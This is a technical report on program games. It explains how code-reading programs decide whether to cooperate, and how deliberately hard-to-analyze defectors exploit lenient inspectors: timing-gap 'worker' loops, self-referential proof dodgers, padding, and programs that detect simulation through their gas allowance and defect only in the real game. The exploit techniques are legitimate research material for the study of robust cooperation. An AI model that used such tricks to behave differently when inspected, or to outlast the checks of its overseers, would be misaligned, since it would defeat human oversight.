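# Exploiting lenient programs with deliberately hard-to-analyze code

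## Program games and the choice to cooperate when inspection fails

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. The programs receive each other's source code, and each then chooses an action for its player. Researchers study this setting because a program can cooperate on condition that the other does too, which allows cooperation between parties who have no other reason to trust one another. To apply that condition, a program has to work out what the other will do, but some code is too hard to analyze in the time available. A lenient program cooperates anyway, so a player can exploit it with a program that defects but is written so that its defection is too hard to detect in time.

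### The Prisoner's Dilemma with and without readable code

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
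| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma. These values are traditional, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses them.

Defecting earns a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it strictly dominates cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that a player needs to know only their own payoffs to follow this reasoning. Both players therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each by cooperating.

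Letting programs make the choice changes nothing as long as the programs cannot read each other. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with Filan, Oesterheld, who researches program games, gives the example of a program that loops ten times and then cooperates. To an opponent that cannot see the code, it is the same as a program that simply cooperates.

The argument for defecting compares 5 with 3 and 1 with 0, which assumes that the other player's action stays fixed when mine changes. That assumption can fail if the other program reads mine before acting, because changing my program can then change its action. The two cells I should compare may therefore lie in different columns.

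Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built the standard version of the game on this point. A program, he observed, is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare. His example compares the two files:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, the other program defects, and the deviating player gets at most 1. Neither player can therefore gain by changing programs alone. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium. Readable code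 thus makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### From comparing text to predicting behavior

The exact-copy program is older than its best-known paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds it in work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998), as well as in Tennenholtz. The program is fragile because it compares source text rather than behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that if a comment is added to one of two copies, they defect against each other. Adding a space or writing the test the other way round ("if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate") has the same effect.

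Players can agree on a program text if they talk beforehand, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart and for several purposes at once, mostly cannot. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. It also considers letting each program carry a list of approved source codes, but rejects this because somebody still has to decide in advance which ones belong on the list.

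Later work therefore focuses on what the other program will do, regardless of how its author wrote it. An inspection is any attempt to work this out. There are broadly three ways to inspect a program.

The most direct way for a program to predict its opponent's move is to run the opponent with its own source code as the input. If both programs simply do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that sometimes cooperates without running its opponent and otherwise copies the move the opponent makes against it. The occasional unconditional move ends the chain of simulations.

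A program can also search a formal system for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, finding a proof guarantees that the other program cooperates. Two programs that each search for a proof of the other's cooperation can both succeed, whereas two programs that naively simulate each other would loop forever.

A program can also read the code, by looking for telltale patterns, comparing it with known programs, or asking a language model about it. The exact-copy test is an extreme case of this. Reading usually takes the fewest resources, and Filan, who took part in a tournament of such programs, thought simple checks of the text were better than nothing for entrants who could not do more.

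The exact-copy test always finishes with an answer. Comparing two files takes an amount of time that depends on their length, and the result is "same" or "different". Designers gave up this guarantee when they moved from comparing programs' text to analyzing their behavior, which does not always produce a clear answer.

### Why some inspections settle nothing

The basic obstacle is the halting problem, a result from the theory of computation. No program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "loops forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker exists.

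Rice's theorem extends the result from stopping to any property that depends only on a program's behavior and that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Cooperates with my program" is one example. For any program *a* and input *i*, one can write a player that first runs *a* on *i* and then cooperates. If a player that never finishes counts as a defector, this player cooperates exactly when *a* stops on *i*. An inspector that could always tell whether such a player cooperates could therefore solve the halting problem.

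The theorem rules out any method that can determine what every program will do, but inspectors can still do this for many programs, such as a one-line program that returns "defect".

Designers of program games usually set rules to deal with programs that might never stop. Tennenholtz uses a programming language without loops, in which every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues admit only programs that stop when played against each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows programs that may run forever, but assigns them a default action such as defection. If every program is certain to stop, there is no theoretical barrier to inspection, because an inspector can run the other program until it finishes.

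An inspector may have to act before it can finish analyzing another program, so it has an inspection budget, which is the most time, computation steps or proof length it can use. A program that takes a billion steps to choose its action will outlast a simulation that stops after a million. Proof search can take even longer. In its simplest version, which tries every possible string of symbols in alphabetical order, the work grows exponentially with the length of the proof, according to Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They also show that a search limited to proofs of ten characters cannot establish even that the one-line defector defects, because writing the proof down takes more than ten characters.

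An inspection is inconclusive if it uses up its budget without settling whether the other program cooperates. This depends on both the program and the budget, so an inspector with a thousand times the resources may settle the same code easily. The inspector has more work to do than the program's author, because the inspector has to work out from the code what the author can know from having designed it.

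### The strict and the lenient default

When an inspection is inconclusive, the program still has to cooperate or defect. Its author has to decide in advance which it will do, and both choices have drawbacks.

A strict program defects when its inspection fails. If its inspections never produce a false verdict, it is what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. This policy puts honest complex programs at a disadvantage, since they cooperate with cooperators but are hard to analyze for reasons unrelated to exploitation. For example, software that buys supplies for a large company may run to a million lines because purchasing is complicated, and a strict program that can't analyze it will defect. If the honest program predicts this, it also defects, and each side gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.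 If the honest program fails to predict the defection and cooperates, it gets 0.

A lenient program cooperates after an inconclusive inspection with probability *q*, its leniency rate. At *q* = 1 it always cooperates in that case, and a strict program, with *q* = 0, never does. Leniency lets both players still earn 3 points each when one of them is the honest complex program, but it also benefits anyone who can make an inspection fail.

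For programs that search for proofs, Critch and colleagues call the lenient default CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") and the strict default DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation").

Two hypothetical programs illustrate the exploit. Both call `inspect(x, y)`, which tries to predict what program `x` does against program `y` and always returns "cooperates", "defects" or "undecided" within a fixed compute budget.

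```
def lenient(other):
    if inspect(other, lenient) == "defects":
        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE      # includes "undecided"

def opaque_defector(other):
    if inspect(opaque_defector, other) == "defects":
        return COOPERATE  # makes that verdict false
    return DEFECT
```

The second program runs the inspection routine on itself, then cooperates if the routine returns "defects" and defects if it returns "cooperates". Either verdict would be false, so a routine that never makes a mistake has to return "undecided". The lenient program then cooperates and gets 0, while the other program defects and gets 5.

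This repeats the halting-problem trick, except that both programs now stop. They take about the same time because each calls the routine once, so a time limit long enough for the lenient program will generally be long enough for its exploiter. A different inspector with a larger computing budget could run the opaque defector to the end and detect the defection, but the opaque defector's author can then copy that inspector into the program instead.

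The opaque defector gains nothing against a strict program with the same routine. The verdict is still "undecided", so both programs defect and each player gets 1. A player who expects strict opponents therefore has no reason to write unreadable code and some reason to write readable code. Critch and colleagues count this in favor of strictness, since it does not reward opponents made of "spaghetti code" that a strict program cannot analyze efficiently. The argument is good where players can easily simplify their programs, but much weaker where the complexity is useful, because strictness then penalizes players for something they cannot easily change. How far leniency can go depends on the payoffs and on how many of the unreadable programs are defectors.

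*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) suggests that a program facing unfamiliar code may need graded confidence about what the code will do before any proof is available. Levine points to logical induction, a method that assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs come in. A program could then treat undecided cases differently, cooperating with unreadable code that looks 90 percent likely to cooperate and defecting on code that looks 40 percent likely to. The program's author would still have to choose the threshold, and an opponent who can read it in the source code can write a program that meets it.

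### Undecided and misled inspectors

Hard-to-analyze code can defeat an inspector in two ways, which need different fixes. The opaque defector above leaves its inspector undecided, so the inspector falls back on its default. Other code misleads the inspector into the false verdict "cooperates". The default is then never used, so a strict program is fooled just as a lenient one is. Lowering *q* to zero therefore prevents only the first kind of loss.

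The likely failure depends largely on the method of inspection. A sound proof system may fail to prove that the other program cooperates, but it cannot prove this falsely. Running the other program is nearly as safe if that program is deterministic and the simulation reproduces the real game exactly. It is less safe if the program chooses at random, since it may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the game.

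Reading the code offers no such protection. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. The winning program, as he remembers it, contained the right words and defected anyway. Language models read code far better than a word search does, but they also make mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models to predict, from source code alone, whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model got 88 percent right. It was wrong about roughly one program in eight, and because the task allowed only two labels, it could not mark any of those answers as "undecided". A designer who uses such a reader should measure its false "cooperates" verdicts separately from its failures to reach a verdict, because a single accuracy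 figure combines the two and changing the default affects only the second.

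## Testing a lenient program against code that outlasts simulation

A program that simulates its opponent has to wait for the simulation to finish. If both programs have the same time limit, an opponent can finish within the limit and still take longer than the other program can wait. A slow defector can therefore exploit a lenient program.

### The gap between a legal run and a finished simulation

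Suppose every program must return its action within B seconds. A program that simulates its opponent also needs time to load the opponent's code, start the simulation, read the result and return its own action. If this overhead takes o seconds, the simulation can last at most B − o seconds. What happens then depends on how long the opponent takes to choose, t:

- If t is at most B − o, the simulation finishes and shows the opponent's action.
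- If t is more than B − o but no more than B, the opponent plays legally, but the inspector has to abandon the simulation before it ends.
- If t is more than B, the opponent breaks the limit and suffers whatever penalty the rules set.

If B = 10 and o = 0.5 (a value assumed for this example), a defector that needs 9.8 seconds is in the gap. The lenient program abandons its simulation after 9.5 seconds and cooperates. The defector returns "defect" on time, so the lenient program gets 0 and the defector gets 5.

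A longer limit does not help, because the opponent gets the extra time too. At B = 1,000, the defector only has to take 999.8 seconds.

If the inspector runs m simulations one after another, each can last only (B − o)/m seconds.

| Simulations (m) | Longest opponent the inspector can finish | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 seconds | 9.5 to 10 seconds |
| 2 | 4.75 seconds | 4.75 to 10 seconds |

The second simulation makes the gap about ten times as wide, increasing it from half a second to more than five seconds. Because the speed of a real machine varies, a defector will sometimes miss the half-second gap, but the wider one is easy to hit. Running the simulations in parallel avoids the problem only if the limit is on elapsed time rather than total computation. Simulated code may also run more slowly than the original, and if it takes three times as long, both thresholds fall to a third of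 their original values.

A designer might want two simulations to find out whether the opponent would cooperate even with a defector, or to catch opponents that defect at random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which one player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the other. The $3 doubles to $6 if sent, and the recipient then either keeps it all or returns $4. The sender's program simulates the recipient's program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4.

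The second simulation is necessary in that game. If the recipient's program keeps everything with probability x, its expected payoff against a single simulation is (1 − x)(2 + 4x), which reaches $2.25 at x = 1/4, more than the $2 it gets from always being fair. Against two simulations, the payoff is (1 − x)²(2 + 4x), which never exceeds $2.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that simulates its opponent once and copies the result makes random defection unprofitable. An opponent that defects with probability x has an expected payoff of 3 − x − x², which is highest at x = 0. A second run would widen the payoff gap between always cooperating and defecting at random, but with no benefit here, so a designer should check whether the game needs a second run before adding one.

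### Idle delay and real computation

A defector can use up the time in two ways, and only one of them is hard to deal with.

```
def sleeper(other):
    sleep(9.8)
    return DEFECT

def worker(other):
    x = SEED
    for i in range(N):       # takes 9.8 seconds in total
        x = scramble(x)
    if x % 2 == 0:
        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE
```

The delay in `sleeper` has no effect on what the program does. An inspector can delete the delay and run the rest, or notice that the program's only return value is "defect" and skip the simulation. The same is true of a program that does ten seconds of arithmetic and never uses the result. An entrant in a 2013 tournament used this kind of idle delay, waiting nine seconds before defecting.

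*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post about ways to inspect programs with less computation, uses a similar test to look for cooperators. Its inspector checks whether every reachable return statement in a program returns "cooperate".

That test doesn't work on `worker`, which contains both return statements. The final value of `x` determines which one runs, so deleting the loop removes the information the inspector needs. If `scramble` is a good cryptographic hash function, nobody knows a faster way to get that value than to apply the function N times in order. Extra processors don't help, because each step uses the result of the previous one.

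Whoever writes `worker` can run the loop once before submitting the program, with no deadline, and see whether the final number is even. If it is odd, they swap the two return statements. After about ten seconds of preparation, they know that the program defects, while the inspector has to find this out during play.

The head start does not make the program faster. The author cannot write the answer into the code, because the inspector would find it there, so the program has to run the whole loop again during the game, and the limit B restricts how long that loop can be. An inspector with mB + o seconds could finish simulating any legal opponent that runs at normal speed. In the example, that means 10.5 seconds for one simulation or 20.5 for two. The rules can give that much time to one side, such as a central auditor that inspects everyone, but they cannot give each of two players more time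 than the other.

Swapping the return statements in `worker` makes it cooperate after the same amount of work. An honest complex program may look much like this, since its action may really depend on a long calculation. An inspector that runs out of time partway through the loop cannot tell the cooperator from the defector.

### Recursion as an innocent cause

Programs can also use up each other's time without anyone intending it, because two programs that simulate each other continue until a time limit stops them. Suppose two copies of a lenient simulator meet, each with a 9.5-second limit on its simulation. The outermost timer started first, so it runs out first. Both programs then cooperate, but only because that is their default, whereas two strict simulators would defect.

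A program that runs out of time can't distinguish this case from a slow defector. A designer who wants to treat timeouts as a sign of bad intent therefore has to deal with recursion first.

A program can simulate its opponent against a simple stand-in, such as a program that always cooperates. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* finds that this ends the recursion after two calls when the opponent is itself a simple simulator. But the opponent can also read the stand-in's code, so it can cooperate with the stand-in and defect against the real program.

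Oesterheld's program, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids the endless recursion while still simulating the real game:

```
def grounded_fairbot(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return COOPERATE
    return other(grounded_fairbot)
```

ε is the small probability that the program cooperates without running a simulation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a repeated-game strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The unconditional cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's first round.

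When two of these programs play each other, each call has probability ε of ending the chain. The call that ends it returns "cooperate", and every program above it copies that answer, so both players cooperate. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

In an interview with Oesterheld on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, Filan objected that this was wasteful. With a small ε, the programs call each other for a long time without producing any new information. Oesterheld agreed and suggested running the opponent through a compiler that recognizes the pattern. The compiler could determine that the chain can end only in "cooperate" and return that answer without making the calls. This would help with opponents of a familiar form, but it would not shorten a calculation like the one in `worker`.

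A larger ε also shortens the chain, but it makes the program cooperate unconditionally with defectors more often. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives two thirds as the highest ε at which two of these programs are in equilibrium. It also shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and the strict proof-searching program DUPOC cooperate with each other. The proof ignores running time, though. Under a time limit, the FairBot would have to simulate DUPOC's entire proof search before time ran out.

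### What the 2025 work adds

The ε-grounded FairBot does not extend easily to three players. If it simulates both opponents with probability 1 − ε, each call leads to an average of 2 − 2ε further calls, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2. The probability p that the process stops satisfies p = ε + (1 − ε)p², because both simulations have to stop. For ε below 1/2 the solution is p = ε/(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.1 the programs would finish only one time in nine.

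Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program set at the start how deep its simulations will go. The program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, and gives them the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed. Simulated programs of the same design then get a lower count, so the nesting must end. Their input also doesn't show that they are in a simulation.

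This design works for any number of players and lets a program respond to a whole simulated history rather than only one previous move. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player a higher payoff than the others could limit them to. They can sustain fewer outcomes without one.

The running time is still a problem unless the programs save their results. In a two-player game with a count of 10, the method makes 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 simulation calls, but only 20 are distinct. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without saved results, the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have ε below 1/2. With saved results, it is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε if the programs' own decision rules are fast.

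These results concern recursion and assume no deadline. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs fail to halt against each other, and their later results exclude programs written to run forever in response to what another program does. A program like `worker` halts, so it meets this halting requirement. With unlimited time, their programs would wait 9.8 seconds and detect that it defects.

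### Why a hard time limit reopens the gap

Suppose the ε-grounded FairBot has to stop simulating after 9.5 seconds and each nested call takes 0.05 seconds, so it has time for 190 calls. At ε = 0.01, the probability that two copies need more than that is 0.99¹⁹¹, or about 15 percent, so a version that defects when time runs out would defect against its own copy that often. Raising ε to 0.05 cuts this to roughly one game in 18,000.

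A designer who keeps ε small has a good reason to choose the lenient default, because most timeouts in testing will come from friendly programs. But `worker` exploits that default. `worker` makes no nested calls, so the random stopping rule never shortens its run. The FairBot cooperates unconditionally with probability ε, and otherwise it times out and cooperates by default.

The strict version has drawbacks too. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second, copies the result if it gets one, and otherwise defects. BudgetBot can cooperate, but it can also time out against the ε-grounded FairBot and defect by mistake.

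The post also describes an inspector that tries to avoid the simulation by editing the opponent's code. It replaces every call that simulates the inspector with the answer "cooperate" and then checks whether the edited program can still defect. This removes the recursion, but also the slow step that causes BudgetBot to time out. The inspector therefore predicts that BudgetBot will cooperate, and cooperates with it. In the actual game, BudgetBot may run out of time and defect. Changing the inspector's default would not prevent this mistake, because the inspector reaches a false "cooperates" verdict.

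A commenter on the post suggests limiting computation with "gas", an allowance of computation steps. Each program starts with a fixed amount and passes some of it to the program it simulates, which does the same in turn. If the first program has 10 units and each program keeps 0.5, the recursion ends after about 20 levels. The innermost program then takes its default action and the programs above it copy that action, so two lenient simulators cooperate and two strict ones defect.

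Gas makes recursion predictable, but an opponent can still outlast a simulation. If it needs 9.8 units, it can finish in the real game, where it has 10, but not in a simulation with 9.5. Gas may also create a new weakness. If programs can read their remaining gas, a defector can defect when it has the full 10 units and cooperate when it has less. It then cooperates in every simulation and defects in the real game, which fools strict programs too. To prevent this, the rules have to hide the amount from programs and end a program's run as soon as its gas is gone, so that it cannot learn how much it had and act on that.

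The basic exploit appeared early, in a forum discussion after a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament. One participant proposed a new version in which programs could read each other's code and use up to 10,000 instructions per turn. Running out would give both players zero. Another replied with a "cloaked" tit for tat, which would play tit for tat until the last three rounds and then defect. Its obfuscated code would take exactly 10,000 instructions to produce a move, so any inspector that needed even one instruction for itself could not finish simulating it.

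Someone answered that their program would defect whenever it could not finish its calculation, and the proposer conceded that an obfuscated decision process was evidence of sneakiness. Another suggestion was to stop the analysis after 9,500 instructions and switch to a simple strategy, though its author recognized that this would give opponents an incentive to run for almost the full instruction limit. Here B is 10,000 and o is 500, so any opponent that takes between 9,501 and 10,000 instructions is in the gap.

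### A short test procedure

A tester can estimate o by timing the lenient program against a one-line cooperator, then count the simulations it runs and calculate the threshold (B − o)/m. The next step is to run the program against versions of `worker` that defect after 1 second, 2 seconds and so on up to B, and note the delay at which it starts to cooperate. If that delay is well below the threshold, simulated code is running more slowly than the original or the estimate of o is too low.

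The remaining tests use the example values B = 10, o = 0.5 and m = 1.

| Opponent | Outcome that reveals a weakness |
|---|---|
| `sleeper`, which waits 9.8 seconds and defects | The lenient program cooperates. It is waiting out a delay that it could skip. |
| `worker`, set to defect after 9.8 seconds | The lenient program cooperates. The exploit works. |
| `worker` with its return statements swapped, so that it cooperates | The lenient program defects, but cooperates with the defecting version. It is relying on a misleading feature of the code. |
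| A copy of the lenient program | Both cooperate, but only after using the whole budget. A stricter default would end their cooperation. |
| BudgetBot, with its one-second limit | Both defect, or BudgetBot defects alone. The lenient program takes too long for others to simulate. |
| A program that cooperates if its time allowance is below 10 seconds and otherwise defects | The lenient program cooperates. The opponent can detect the simulation, and lowering the leniency rate will not help. |

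If the lenient program makes random choices, each test needs to be repeated. About 400 runs against the defecting `worker` are enough to estimate the leniency rate *q* to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. At ten seconds per run, that takes a little over an hour.

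## Testing a lenient program against code with no short proof

A program that searches for proofs can prove in a few lines that `sleeper` defects, however long the delay, because it does not have to run its opponent. But any real search must stop at some maximum proof length. A lenient program will cooperate with an opponent that defects if every proof of the defection is longer than that limit.

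### CUPOD and DUPOC

Critch and colleagues define the two standard programs of this kind. In simplified form:

```
def cupod_k(other):
    if proof_search(k, "other defects against cupod_k"):
        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE

def dupoc_k(other):
    if proof_search(k, "other cooperates with dupoc_k"):
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

The search tries every string of up to *k* characters and reports whether any is a valid proof of the statement. CUPOD(k) is lenient, because it cooperates when it finds no proof, and DUPOC(k) is strict.

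If the proof system is sound, each program has a guarantee that takes one line to prove:

- **CUPOD(k) never exploits anyone.** It defects only after finding a proof that the other program defects, and a sound system proves only true statements, so the other program really does defect.
- **Nobody can exploit DUPOC(k).** It cooperates only after finding a proof that the other program cooperates, so the other program really does cooperate.

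CUPOD can cooperate with a defector, and DUPOC can defect against a cooperator. If their proof-search budget is small enough, both will do so even against one-line programs.

| | Against a one-line defector | Against a one-line cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD(10) | cooperates, gets 0 | cooperates, gets 3 |
| CUPOD(10⁹) | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 3 |
| DUPOC(10) | defects, gets 1 | defects, gets 5 |
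| DUPOC(10⁹) | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 3 |

No proof about either opponent fits into ten characters, so CUPOD(10) and DUPOC(10) both take their default actions. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is far more than enough to prove that the one-line defector defects. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out that proof by hand.

Nobody could run CUPOD(10⁹) as written, or even CUPOD(10). With 100 printable characters, there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten characters, and checking a billion of them per second would take more than 3,000 years. Real theorem provers use heuristics to guide their search, so they can miss proofs that are well within the length limit. This makes a real prover easier to exploit than the theory suggests, because the defector's defection can have a short proof as long as the prover is unlikely to find it.

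### Making every proof of defection long

The direct way to prove that `worker` defects is to follow its run. The proof states the starting value of `x` and its value after each step, ending with an even value. Its length grows with the number of steps, N. If we assume each step takes 1,000 characters to write out, a million steps take a billion characters, and CUPOD(10⁹) runs out of budget.

A computer can run a million such steps in about a second. A program that simulated `worker` would easily catch this defector, so a designer should have the program try simulating before it searches for proofs.

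Some proof checkers can carry out a calculation themselves and accept the result as a single step. The proof that `worker` defects then stays short, but checking it takes as long as the calculation, so the designer must again rely on a time limit, with the same gap just below it.

A long run does not guarantee a long proof, because a proof can skip the run. Suppose SEED is even in this program:

```
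def counter(other):
    x = SEED
    for i in range(N):
        x = x + 2
    if x % 2 == 0:
        return DEFECT
    return COOPERATE
```

Adding 2 to an even number gives another even number, so `x` is even at the end whatever N is. The proof takes a few lines even if the loop runs for a year.

Another shortcut is to show that every branch of the program returns "defect", so there is no need to work out which branch runs. This shortcut can be used on OBot, one of the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study. OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both a program that always cooperates and one that always defects. It runs these two tests in that order and defects as soon as one fails.

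OBot defects against CUPOD whether or not CUPOD passes the first test, which checks that it cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. If CUPOD fails, OBot defects at once. If CUPOD passes, OBot goes on to the other test, which CUPOD fails because it defects against the unconditional defector. CUPOD can therefore prove that OBot defects without following the run. Following it would require a proof that CUPOD's own search finds nothing, which may be too long for the budget. CUPOD finds the shorter proof, and both programs defect.

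To exploit CUPOD, a defector has to block both shortcuts. It needs a "cooperate" branch that no short argument can rule out, and a calculation with no simple pattern like the evenness of `x`. With a good hash function, `worker` seems to meet both conditions, but only in the sense that nobody knows a shortcut.

A different design comes with a guarantee. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof that it defects and cooperates if it finds one. They use it to show that a proof that a search fails can need a larger budget than the search itself. It takes only a small change to turn AntiBot into an exploiter of CUPOD(k):

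```
def proof_dodger_k(other):
    if proof_search(k, "proof_dodger_k defects against other"):
        return COOPERATE
    return DEFECT
```

If there were a proof of at most *k* characters that this program defects against CUPOD(k), the program would find it and cooperate. The proof's conclusion would then be false, which is impossible in a sound system. So no such proof exists, and the program defects. CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of the same statement with the same length limit, finds none and cooperates. The defector gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0, for every *k*.

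This is the opaque defector from the start of the report, with proof search as its inspection routine. It takes about as long to run as CUPOD, whereas `worker` can run in a second and still get past a proof search with a billion-character budget.

Defection is much easier to prove when it follows from a search that succeeds, because producing what the search finds is enough to prove that it succeeds. Duclaux and colleagues also define CupodTrollBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent is CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. When the two play each other, CUPOD(k) finds a proof that CupodTrollBot will defect, so both defect. A tester who tries only defectors of this kind will overestimate how safe the lenient program is.

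### When padding is enough

Someone could also pad a one-line defector with a million lines of comments, or of code that never runs. Whether this helps depends on whether a proof about the program has to include its full source code.

In Critch and colleagues' design, padding a program with irrelevant code achieves little. The proof checker receives the opponent's source code separately, and proofs refer to the opponent as `opp`, so a proof can use the line that matters without copying the rest.

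Padding does work in Duclaux and colleagues' system, where statements contain only symbols for arithmetic and the two actions. A statement about a program has to include an expression that encodes the whole program, and a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. If the expression is longer than *k* symbols, no proof about the program fits within *k*. The padding could be code that never runs, but not comments, which the encoding would drop. Defeating a budget of 10⁹ could take up to about a billion symbols of padding.

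A designer can prevent this by capping the length of submitted programs well below *k*, or by making the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives its programs a budget of *k* plus an allowance that grows slightly faster than that length. It also lets proofs use abbreviations, so a long piece of code needs to appear in full only once in a proof.

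Neither measure helps against `worker`, which is a few lines long however many steps it runs.

### How a strict program exploits a lenient one by accident

A program can exploit CUPOD even if its author has never heard of CUPOD. For example, purchasing software might turn down a deal because of the result of a long calculation about prices. If CUPOD can't prove the result, it cooperates and gets 0.

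DUPOC is a more surprising case, because it is designed for mutual cooperation. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, so DUPOC gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0. This holds for every *k*, so giving both programs more computation doesn't change the result.

Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome in 2022 for large *k* and listed it as an open problem. They saw an obvious way to try to prove it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD's code, so the two programs should do opposite things. Since no program can exploit DUPOC, it would have to be the one that defects.

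The problem was that the swap does not change the proof checker, which both programs call. Suppose the checker represents cooperation as 0 and defection as 1. Arithmetic treats 0 and 1 differently, so a proof that some program defects might be a few characters longer than the matching proof that its mirror image cooperates. With a hard limit of *k* characters, one search could then succeed while the other fails.

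Duclaux and colleagues avoid the problem by using a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. It consists of ordinary arithmetic with three additions:

1. The system has a symbol for each action and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. It includes this axiom in both orders, so swapping the symbols turns every axiom into an axiom.
2. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts the same. If you swap the two actions throughout a proof, you get another valid proof of exactly the same length.
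3. The expression that names a program contains the action symbols. An ordinary code number would not, so after a swap it would still refer to DUPOC. With the new names, the swap turns "DUPOC(k)" into "CUPOD(k)".

CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects against it, and DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. In this system the two statements are exact mirror images, so either both have a proof within *k* symbols or neither does.

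| | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|
| Both searches succeed | cooperates | defects |
| Both searches fail | defects | cooperates |

If both searches succeeded, DUPOC would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD would then defect. A sound system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches must fail. The argument doesn't require estimating the length of a proof, so it works for every *k*. Duclaux and colleagues also checked it in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

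The theorem applies to this particular proof system and to programs that are exact mirror images of each other and have equal budgets. The 5–0 outcome disappears if either program has a much larger budget than the other. If CUPOD had the larger budget, it could prove that DUPOC's search fails and would defect too. If DUPOC had it, it could prove that CUPOD cooperates and would cooperate as well. But the straightforward proof that a search fails goes through every string the search tries, so the larger budget may have to be exponentially larger, and doubling CUPOD's budget would probably not be enough.

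### Why two lenient programs defect on each other

CUPOD also does badly against its own copy, even though one might expect both programs to cooperate. Each copy defects only if it finds a proof that the other defects. Such a proof would seem to need a proof that the other copy finds a proof that the first copy defects, and so on forever, so both searches would seem to fail.

Two DUPOCs seem to face the same problem, except that they would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 percent expected the search to end without finding a proof and both programs to defect.

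They were wrong. If *k* is large enough, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Programs with a budget need a version that keeps track of length:

*Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k above some value, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then there is a threshold above which P(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols.*

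For CUPOD, let P(k) be "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". If P(k) has a proof of at most *k* symbols, CUPOD(k) finds it and defects, which makes P(k) true. The system can prove this directly from the code, so the condition of the theorem holds. For *k* above the threshold, the proof of defection therefore exists, and both copies find it and defect instead of using their lenient default.

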